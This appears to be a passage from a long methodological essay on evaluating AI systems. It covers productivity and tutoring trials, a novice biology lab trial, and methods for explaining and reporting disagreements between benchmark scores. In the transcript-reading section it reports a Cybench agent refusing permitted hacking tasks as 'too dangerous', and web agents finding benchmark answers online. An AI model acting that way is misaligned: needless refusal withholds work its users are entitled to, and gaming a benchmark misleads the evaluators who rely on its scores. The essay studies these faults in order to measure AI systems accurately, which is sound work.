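Meanwhile, AI companies were citing SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, as evidence of their models' progress. The two results conflict only if a model that can fix a bug by itself must also save time for a person who would otherwise have fixed it. The developers in the trial knew their projects, so they probably needed less help than most programmers. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the output and checking it, and benchmark scores don't include that time.

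Willison's other theory is that people need far more practice than they expect before these tools make them much faster. The participants' experience with AI varied, but 16 people are too few to reliably compare those with more experience to those with less. The trial is good evidence that these developers were slower with AI, but it is much weaker evidence about why.

The result describes tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. The developers' mistaken estimates will probably be useful to evaluators for longer. People who had just done the work got the direction of the effect wrong, so a survey of users can't replace measuring the outcome.

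### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to approve the change before it becomes part of the software. That approval is a better criterion than the tests, and METR checked how often the two agree.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR adjusted the result using their decisions on human-written changes as a baseline. If an agent scores 60% on the benchmark, maintainers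 would therefore accept its first attempt at only about 30% of the problems.

A summary on daily.dev lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality among the reasons for rejection. The functional failures are the most serious for the benchmark, because its tests are supposed to catch them.

This comparison is unusually clean because both judgments are of the same code, so the gap can't come from a different model, prompt or budget. However, the agents had no chance to revise rejected changes, as a human developer can, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better.

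Automated tests can also reject correct solutions, because developers often write them to check one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. Suppose 60 of 100 fixes pass the tests, and maintainers would accept 30 of those and 5 of the 40 that fail. The benchmark score is 60%, but maintainers would accept only 35% of the fixes, because 30 passed wrongly and 5 failed wrongly.

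The merge study may well help explain the 2025 slowdown, since developers have to spend time repairing code they can't accept. But METR didn't measure how long the repairs would take, and the two studies used different people and tasks.

### METR's newer estimates

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and the latest tools. In February 2026, METR judged the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who refused are probably those AI helps most, so the experiment likely underestimates the speedup.

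This bias can be large. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 5%, for an average of 22.5%. If only a quarter of the first group takes part but everyone in the second does, the measured average is

(0.25 × 40% + 1 × 5%) / 1.25 = 12%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers' predictions were somewhat informative, even though developers in the earlier trial had been wrong about the overall effect.

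METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it warns that the data are "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase", as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

For its next estimate, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work, according to ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026). Their median answers were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast (METR, 2026).

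METR expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value, and simple arithmetic suggests one reason. If AI makes half of someone's work three times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5

times as fast. People may also use AI for extra tasks that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which falls within the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two figures describe different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the survey relies on the kind of judgement that was wrong in the trial. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it studied, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier finding in mind.

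AI was probably speeding up many developers by early 2026, but nobody has measured well by how much. None of these estimates covers the stronger models released since.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

In biology, models have done very well on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about biology research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work.

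Written tests can't show whether that happens in a laboratory, so Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3.

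The trial was well protected against bias because Hong and colleagues registered it in advance and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the results don't reflect those safeguards.

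| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. The results show no benefit from AI, but only nine people completed the tasks, too few to rule one out. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

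Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. The trial's results are consistent with that ratio but not with the predicted increase of 15 percentage points, since the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −9 to +6 points. The forecasters were badly wrong about how hard the tasks were, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success.

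The evidence for a modest benefit comes from the other outcomes. People with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results because the same people took part in each step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the main one.

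The result for regular attenders is the only significant one in the table. It is easy to overrate because it is one of many comparisons and AI could have affected who kept attending.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that the written tests don't measure what novices need. Experts write the questions in technical language, and novices often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question the way an expert can. The second is that some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

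The other explanation is that the models could provide enough information, but the participants couldn't get it from them. For example, 40% of the people with access to AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task, which is weak evidence that more use wouldn't have helped. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, so better prompting might not have been enough.

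An evaluator could learn more by asking experts to use the same models on the novices' problems. If the experts got much better answers, the novices' prompts were probably at fault. If the novices got equally good answers but still failed, they must have had trouble recognising good advice or carrying it out.

The comparison group also matters. A model earns credit on a knowledge test for every correct answer, including those anyone could find online. The trial measures only how much AI helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone, so a model can do very well on the test and add little in the laboratory.

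Even the trial only approximates the outcome that governments worry about. Participants received a working laboratory and did the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real project. But they were novices using models from mid-2025, and current models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials with people can also produce conflicting results. In three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, the effects ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative.

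- **Sierra Leone.** Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Google's Gemini in maths lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons or to continue as usual.
- **Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools over two years. They randomly chose grades in which students behind in maths would practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo.
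- **Maryland.** In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some university instructors' classes an AI study assistant for a semester.

The effects are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out students' results are. The gain of 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

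| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 or older | Middle-school students behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they met the AI | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | In a chat window beside the exercises | As an optional assistant |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per classroom | Median student asked for help in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% of students used it at all |
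| Compared with | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions | Classes without the assistant |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside company | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD per school year | −0.37 SD |

The Maryland figure compares classes taking the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

The true effects in Sierra Leone and Tennessee may be the same. The estimates differ by about 0.20 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.44, which is wide mostly because the Sierra Leone estimate is imprecise. The difference between Sierra Leone and Maryland is larger. Even with the largest standard error that a significant result allows, its interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.1 SD, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

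An SD isn't quite the same unit everywhere, though these comparisons treat it as one. In Tennessee's second year, the same gain was 0.084 of the SD for all students in the schools and 0.116 of the SD for the control group, whose scores were less spread out.

Other experiments suggest that Maryland is the unusual case. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 earlier studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But that interval is for the average, so a single trial can fall well outside it without being wrong.

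### What explains the differences?

Students used the tutor most in the trial with the largest gain, so greater use may explain that gain. Google and Fab AI estimate that each hour with Gemini in Sierra Leone added 0.016 SD. In Tennessee, the gain was 0.007 SD per hour on Khan Academy, but that time includes many hours when students weren't talking to the tutor. Both figures are too uncertain to show that an hour of use raised scores more in Sierra Leone.

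Neither trial randomly varied how many hours students used the tutor, so neither can show what more use would do. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by randomly giving some primary-school students a human tutor alongside an AI reading platform. Oreopoulos and Low report that these students used the platform more, but their achievement didn't improve. The students still used it for only minutes a week, so a larger increase might have raised achievement.

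The gains in Tennessee resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Only 14.5% of students' messages to Khanmigo contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or low-effort replies. Oreopoulos and Low think the gains came mainly from structured practice, but they can't prove this from their study because students in the program got the practice and the tutor together. In addition, 14 of the 18 schools had some software in their ordinary remedial sessions, so the control group was often using it too.

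A related experiment in the same school district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, does test the AI separately. It randomly gave more than 6,000 students practice software with or without AI help. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. A week later, students who had to master each topic before moving on showed some sign of a benefit, but it was only marginally significant.

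**Type of student.** In Sierra Leone, each additional SD of maths skill at the start increased the benefit by 0.195 SD. The Tennessee students started about 0.7 SD below the average for their grades. If the Sierra Leone pattern held there, their expected gain would be

0.258 − 0.195 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12 SD,

which would remove about two thirds of the gap between the two trials. This is speculative, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Oreopoulos and Low also found no clear link between students' starting level and their benefit, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

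*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains of 0.26 SD for classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools, so being a university student doesn't by itself explain the losses in Maryland. Instructor involvement is a promising explanation for the difference, and teachers also planned the lessons in Sierra Leone. But none of these trials compared the same tool with and without a teacher's guidance, so this explanation remains tentative.

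**Indirect effects.** The Maryland assistant can't plausibly have lowered grades just by giving bad help to the students who used it. Playtech's *AI la facultate* puts the drop at 4.12 points on a 100-point scale and the share of students who used the assistant at 14.63%. If only those students were affected, each would have had to lose an average of

4.12 / 0.1463 ≈ 28 points.

Unless the result was partly chance, its cause must therefore have reached students who never opened the assistant. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other AI tools. The trial didn't test this explanation. Activity on the university's course website fell by 0.90 SD in classes with access, which is consistent with students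 changing how they studied but doesn't show why.

The trial had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors, so chance could also have affected the grades more than you would expect from the number of students. If a few strict graders happened to be in the group with the assistant, grades there would be lower even if the students had learned just as much.

The studies in Sierra Leone and Tennessee used standard maths tests, while the Maryland study used course grades, which can reflect participation and an instructor's standards as well as learning. A common exam at the end of the Maryland courses would have helped show whether students learned less or only received lower grades.

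*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, then tested them on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. These students had actual tutoring sessions, whereas most of the students in Maryland never opened the assistant. An AI tutor can therefore match human tutors in an experiment and still do little for a class that is only given access to it.

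A school system could separate the teacher's contribution from the tutor's by randomly assigning some classrooms to teacher-led lessons with an AI tutor, some to the same lessons without AI, and some to the tutor with no planned lessons.

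## How to explain a disagreement

Testing an explanation for the tutoring results would take another trial. Evaluators who disagree about a benchmark score can usually test their explanations much faster, by changing only one setting at a time and seeing whether the score changes.

A difference between two evaluations should count as explaining a disagreement only if changing that difference alone moves one result towards the other by a stated amount. Suppose one evaluator scores a model at 60% and another scores it at 75%. If the first regrades its answers with the second's grader and its score rises to 66%, the change of grader explains 6 of the 15 points, and 9 still need explaining. Reporting only that the graders were different wouldn't meet this standard, because readers couldn't tell how much that difference affected the score.

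### Possible causes and excuses

Many published accounts of disagreements only list possible causes, like Epoch AI's account of the gap in o3's FrontierMath scores. Such a list is a good place to start, but it doesn't show which causes mattered or how much.

Plausible causes of a disagreement often turn out not to matter. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither of those products beat METR's default software for running agents when measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's software is fairly simple, which was a plausible reason to suspect that its results understate what models can do in their developers' own coding products.

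The same kind of switch mattered a lot on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The benchmark's leaderboard team first ran Opus 4.5 with software called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did much better with Claude Code, especially after he fixed some grading errors. The team spent three days checking his results and declared the benchmark solved, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A difference in agent software can therefore be a major cause of one gap and irrelevant to another, even for the same model.

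An excuse found afterwards is harder to recognize than a list of possible causes, because a measured effect seems to support it. In the earlier example with 198 questions, about 28 answers changed at random between identical runs. If an evaluator whose runs vary that much tries 20 changes that have no real effect, comparing each with a fresh run of the original setup, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will seem to raise the score by 5 points or more. If the evaluator reports only that change, it will look like an explanation for the disagreement.

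Evaluators are less likely to accept a false explanation if they list the suspected differences before testing them, report how many they tested, and repeat any test that seems to explain the disagreement. A real cause also tends to have other effects they can check. If a short output limit lowered the model's score by 6 points, most of the lost points should be on questions that need long answers, and imposing the same limit on the other team's setup should lower its score too.

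### The order of checks

Evaluators should start with the checks that cost least, because these often settle the matter and make the later ones easier to interpret.

| Check | New model runs? |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the versions of the model and the test | No |
| 2. Work out how large a gap chance could cause | No |
| 3. Rescore the stored answers | No |
| 4. Read transcripts | No |
| 5. Rerun with matched settings | Yes |
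| 6. Ask whether the evaluations measure different abilities or different groups of people | Often a whole new study |

Comparing versions of a benchmark can take minutes. Masters and colleagues list two "MATH" scores for Llama 3.1 70B, one from Meta on the full test and one from a leaderboard on only 500 questions. Sometimes the evaluator can also work out, without running anything, how much a difference between versions could change a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 must be between 66.8% (if it failed all the missing problems) and 71.4% (if it solved them all). The missing problems therefore can't explain a gap of 10 points.

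The evaluator should next check whether the disagreement could be due to chance, because there may be nothing to explain. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80%, but the differences weren't significant, and scores varied about as much across runs of the same implementation. Someone who saw only the best and worst results could have wasted time working out why one prompt was better. If chance could account for a gap that still matters for the decision, the evaluator should collect more runs before looking for causes.

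### Why rescoring is exact

When an evaluator scores the same stored answers with two different programs, any difference between the scores comes entirely from the programs. For those answers, the difference has no sampling error. If the score rises from 60% to 66%, the new program accepted more answers, and the evaluator can list every answer on which the two programs disagree.

Generating new answers doesn't isolate a cause in this way. Even if the evaluator changes only the prompt, some answers will also change by chance. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice guide for third-party evaluators. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, which can affect the output.

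With 198 questions and 28 random changes between runs, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If an evaluator changes the prompt and the score rises by 3 points, that is very weak evidence that the new prompt helped. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about seven runs with each prompt. The effect of a scoring change can be measured exactly by rescoring one set of answers, usually within minutes.

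Rescoring is less exact if a language model does the grading, because the grader's verdicts can also vary between runs. Masters and colleagues applied four graders to 5,064 stored answers from BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The graders' scores differed by up to 4.2 points, and their verdicts differed on 274 answers. Evaluators using such a grader should run it several times, or compare its stored verdicts as well as stored answers.

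Ruling out a cause is also useful. Masters and colleagues found that using different rules for scoring or extracting answers changed the score by only 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 point on GPQA. If two teams' GPQA scores differ by 10 points and rescoring changes one of them by 1 point, the teams can look for another cause.

Rescoring can't recover an answer that the model never finished. It also measures the effect of a scoring rule only on the answers that were rescored. The same rule may have a larger effect on another team's answers, so both teams should rescore if they can.

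### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what the model received, wrote and did during a task. It makes sense to read some transcripts before rerunning anything, because reading them costs much less. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of faults that make scores too high or too low. Some web agents found the benchmark's own dataset online, which would raise their scores. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

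Two teams with results for each task should begin with the tasks on which their results differ. In the 198-question example, there are only 28, and someone could read them all in a day. If there are too many to read, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

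Dubois and colleagues illustrate the process with the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. The agent had ten attempts at each task, and its performance was unexpectedly low. In some low-scoring transcripts, the agent declined to take key steps because they were "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed refusals with other wording. The researchers concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results, but that they needed a better detector to measure the effect.

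Finding refusals in one team's transcripts doesn't explain a gap between two teams' scores, because refusals may be just as common in the other team's transcripts. The evaluator has to count them in both. The count also sets an upper limit on how much of the gap refusals can explain. If each team ran 400 attempts, a gap of 15 points is 60 attempts. If 20 of the lower-scoring team's failures included a refusal, preventing those refusals could raise its score by at most 5 points.

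### Rerunning with matched settings

By this stage the evaluator should have a short list of settings that might explain the disagreement. The evaluator can change these one at a time, or copy the other team's entire setup first. If the copy reproduces the other team's score, the cause must be among the settings that changed, and the evaluator can narrow it down by switching half of them back. If it doesn't, testing those settings individually is probably a waste of money, because at least part of the cause is something the evaluator hasn't matched.

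For agents, the surrounding software is a sensible first thing to check. Epoch AI found that switching it changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open-weight models, the company hosting the model can affect scores as much. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, though the size of the difference varied.

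The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers cut responses off below the advertised limit, while others returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures for this test. One provider never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Two evaluators can therefore have identical settings in their code and still run different setups. If a setting that should affect the results has no effect at all, the evaluator should check that the setting reaches the model.

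A disagreement may have no single large cause. Epoch AI points out that many of these choices hardly matter alone but can add up to a substantial difference from a developer's score. An evaluator who tests ten differences and dismisses each one because it moves the score by only about a point could miss most of the explanation.

Two evaluations often do measure different things, as exam questions and laboratory trials do, but this explanation comes last because it is so easy to claim. Any two evaluations differ somehow in what they measure, so someone with a faulty grader could always use this explanation to avoid looking for the fault. It should meet the same standard as the other explanations. If an evaluator thinks two coding tests disagree because one has longer tasks, the gap between their results should shrink when both teams compare only tasks of similar length.

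### Two GPT-4o scores on SWE-bench Verified

Masters and colleagues tried to reconcile two public results for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. Both teams had tested the 13 May 2024 version of the model on the same 500 problems, but one used SWE-agent as its agent software and the other used Agentless. The score with Agentless was 15.6 points higher.

The two agents also differed in how often they submitted no solution. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 problems, while Agentless submitted nothing for 4. Masters and colleagues left the submissions unchanged and changed only the rule for missing ones.

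| Rule for missing submissions | Gap |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 15.6 points |
| Leave them out | 13.3 points |

The rule therefore accounts for 2.3 points, or about 15% of the gap. This explanation meets the standard because one named factor was changed and the resulting change in the gap was reported.

Leaving out problems with missing solutions gives the same result as assuming that each agent would have solved them at the same rate as the other problems. That assumption probably favors SWE-agent, since an agent is more likely to submit nothing when a problem is hard. If so, getting SWE-agent to submit something every time would close less than 2.3 points of the gap. How to count missing solutions also depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants working software should count a missing solution as a failure, whatever caused it.

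The other 13.3 points most likely come from the agent software. This is an inference by elimination, since nobody changed the software piece by piece to see which parts mattered. The two teams may also have differed in ways the public records don't show.

Masters and colleagues are less careful elsewhere in the paper. They list this pair, with the full 15.6-point difference, in their catalogue of discrepancies caused by reporting rules, and classify it as the same output scored in two ways. But the two agents wrote different solutions, and in the paper's own test the reporting rule accounted for only 2.3 points. A reader who saw only the catalogue would think the rule's effect was nearly seven times as large as the test showed.

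### When causes interact

The shares in an explanation don't always add up neatly. Suppose the evaluators who got 60% and 75% ran the same model on the same 500 tasks. The second evaluator used a newer grader and gave the model a larger token budget. Together they work out the score for every combination:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 60% | 66% |
| Large budget | 65% | 75% |

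The new grader alone closes 6 points of the gap and the larger budget alone closes 5, but both together close all 15. The 4 extra points are the interaction, which *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defines for two factors as

f(both changed) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

or 75 − 66 − 65 + 60 = 4.

If the evaluators change the grader first, the grader accounts for 6 points of the difference and the budget accounts for 9. If they change the budget first, the budget accounts for 5 points and the grader accounts for 10. The total is 15 points either way, so an evaluator could make the grader look like the main problem by changing it last.

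Such an interaction could arise if the old grader rejects correct solutions that are long, and the model writes more of those when it has a larger budget. The old grader might then lower the score by 6 points with the small budget and 10 points with the large one. The same could have happened on CORE-Bench, where Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Better agent software produces more correct answers, so a strict grader can wrongly reject more of them.

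Banks have the same problem when the loans, the economic scenario and the model all change between two runs of a loss forecast. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) explains that analysts usually replace one input at a time, and that the resulting shares always add up to the whole difference but depend on the order of replacement. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example, the grader accounts for (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and the budget for (9 + 5) / 2 = 7.

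The Shapley value divides the gap fairly, but with k differences it can take 2ᵏ − 2 runs beyond the original two, which is 30 for five differences and 1,022 for ten. It also isn't the number needed for most practical questions. If the new grader is correct, the evaluators will use it from now on, so the useful fact is that the larger budget raises the score by 9 points under that grader, from 66 to 75%. The Shapley value of 7 points averages in the budget's effect under the old grader. When there are only two causes, it is better to report all four scores, so that readers can work out whichever effect they need.

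In this example, the evaluators can get all four scores without running the model again, provided they both stored the model's answers and differ only in grader and budget. Each evaluator runs the other's grader on its own stored answers. The first evaluator's answers give the top row of the table, and the second's give the bottom row.

Separate runs would cost more and add noise. If the evaluators used a separate run for each of the four scores, and answers changed at random as often as in the 198-question example, the interaction would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. An interaction of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Using each set of answers twice removes much of this noise.

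Some combinations of old and new inputs make no sense. For example, if the new grader looks for a line beginning "Answer:" and only the new prompt asks for one, the grader will fail nearly every response to the old prompt. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as a single input, so the evaluators would report one effect for the prompt and grader together. Evaluators should decide which inputs to group before they see the results.

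### When a gap stays unexplained

Sometimes the available checks explain only part of the gap between two results, often because the other team hasn't shared the model's answers or the settings it used. The evaluator should then ask for them and, if that fails, report the rest of the gap as unexplained. Attributing it to "methodological differences" adds no information, since readers already know that the methods differed.

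If there is money for more tests, it may help to change details that shouldn't affect the results. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes a speed difference of perhaps 10% between two pieces of software that should have performed equally. The cause was how the code lined up in the computer's memory, which the researchers confirmed by building 16 copies of the benchmark with irrelevant constants added. Repeating the original benchmark would never have revealed this, because the alignment was the same every time. An AI evaluator could similarly change the hosting provider or shuffle the answer options.

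People who need a single number may be tempted to average the results. Suppose two evaluations give 62 ± 2 and 74 ± 2, where the second number in each is the standard error. The standard method weights each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The weights are equal here, so the pooled value is 68, with a standard error of

1 / √(1/2² + 1/2²) ≈ 1.4.

This is absurdly precise. It implies a 95% interval of about 65 to 71, which contains neither result.

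Physicists have long had to deal with measurements that disagree by more than their stated errors allow. One method is to multiply the standard errors by the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge. For n results xᵢ with weights wᵢ and pooled value x̄, it is

R = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)).

Each result in the example is 6 points from 68 and has a weight of 1/4, so R = √(36/4 + 36/4) ≈ 4.2. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 1.4 by R increases it to 6.0. The pooled value is still 68, but the approximate 95% interval now runs from 56 to 80.

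*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) reports a Birge ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, so large unexplained disagreements aren't unique to AI. But 16 results give a much better idea of the spread than two do. With two equally precise results, the enlarged standard error is half the gap between them, however precise they are. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) describes a Bayesian version that multiplies the Birge ratio by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)), which gives no usable answer for fewer than four results. Even the interval from 56 to 80 is therefore a rough guess.

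Scaling by the Birge ratio can also leave too much weight on results with small standard errors. Suppose two evaluations give 62 ± 1 and 74 ± 4, and the first has the smaller error because it used many more questions. The pooled value is 62.7, with a standard error enlarged to 2.8. But extra questions don't correct a faulty grader, so it may be wrong to give the first result most of the weight.

Medical researchers usually prefer a random-effects model, which assumes that studies differ by some additional amount and adds this to every study's error. A common version gives 67.4 ± 6.0 for the same two results. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that the random-effects model is also safer, because it still gives a reasonable average when the Birge ratio's assumptions are true, while the Birge ratio can be unreliable when the random-effects assumptions are true.

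### Should the results be pooled at all?

There is a good argument against pooling unexplained results by any method. Newton's constant has one value that every laboratory is trying to measure, but a model's score depends on the setup. If a model gets 62% with a small budget and 74% with a large one, both results are right, and their average, 68%, isn't the score for either setup.

Pooling isn't much better if one of the results is wrong. If a bug lowered the first evaluator's score by 12 points, the true score is near 74. If leaked answers raised the second evaluator's score by 12 points, the true score is near 62. In both cases the pooled value is off by about 6 points, and the interval implies that the true score is most likely near the middle, when that may be the least likely place for it.

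*A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* makes a related objection even for physics. The Birge ratio enlarges every laboratory's error by the same factor, although laboratories can have very different systematic errors.

Pooling is easier to defend when several teams have independently tried to run the same setup, nobody can find a fault, and someone needs one number, perhaps for a chart of progress over time. With only two results, evaluators should report both. On a chart, they can plot both points or a bar from 62 to 74.

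A decision may not need a pooled value. If a developer adds safeguards when a model scores at least 60%, both results lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 70%, the results lead to different decisions, and the developer would skip the safeguards based on the pooled value of 68%, which could easily be wrong. For a dangerous ability, the developer should act on the 74% unless someone shows that leaked answers, cheating or lenient scoring produced it, because a model that really reached 74% in one setup can probably do so again.

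### Reporting a disagreement

A report should give both scores with their uncertainty, the versions of the model and the test, and the known differences between the setups. The database from Ghosh and colleagues can supply some of those differences. The report should list the differences the evaluator tested, including those that had no effect, and give how much each one changed the score and how much of the gap remains. It should also note whether the evaluator named the suspected causes in advance.

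Other people can check the explanation only if the evaluator has kept the evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of the model and any model that grades it, and recording the provider, the exact code version and all settings. Masters and colleagues want evaluators to publish such records with the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out. Storage is rarely a good reason not to publish, since their own records of 1,980 τ-bench runs take up about 180 megabytes. Privacy, licences and secret test questions are better reasons, but an evaluator who can't publish for these reasons can still let the other team rescore the answers privately.

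For the example with the grader and the budget, the report could say:

> We scored the model at 60% on these 500 tasks, and the developer reported 75% for the same release. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Before testing anything, we listed three possible causes: the grader, the token budget and the agent's tools. Regrading our stored answers with the developer's grader raised our score to 66%. The developer regraded its own answers with our grader and got 65%, so its larger token budget adds about 5 points with our grader and about 9 with the developer's. Switching to the developer's tools changed our score by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. We read 30 of the answers on which the graders disagreed, and ours had wrongly rejected 28 of them. We therefore correct our score from 60% to 66% for our token budget, and we accept the developer's 75% for the larger one. We have published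 our answers, both sets of grades and our settings.

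## When agreement is weak evidence

Evaluators look for explanations when two results disagree, but they rarely ask why two results agree. They usually take agreement as a sign that both results are accurate, by an argument like this:

1. Two evaluations gave nearly the same result.
2. If both were accurate, they would give nearly the same result.
3. If either were wrong, they would be unlikely to agree.
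4. So both are probably accurate.

Premise 2 is safe to assume if the evaluations measure the same thing. Premise 3 is weaker because a single mistake can affect both results equally.

Suppose each of two evaluations has a 20% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, a faulty score might be close to the other score only 10% of the time. Agreement then raises the chance that the first score is right from 80% to about 97%. But if the only likely fault is in an answer key that both teams use, their scores will agree whether the key is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 80%.

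### What evaluations can share

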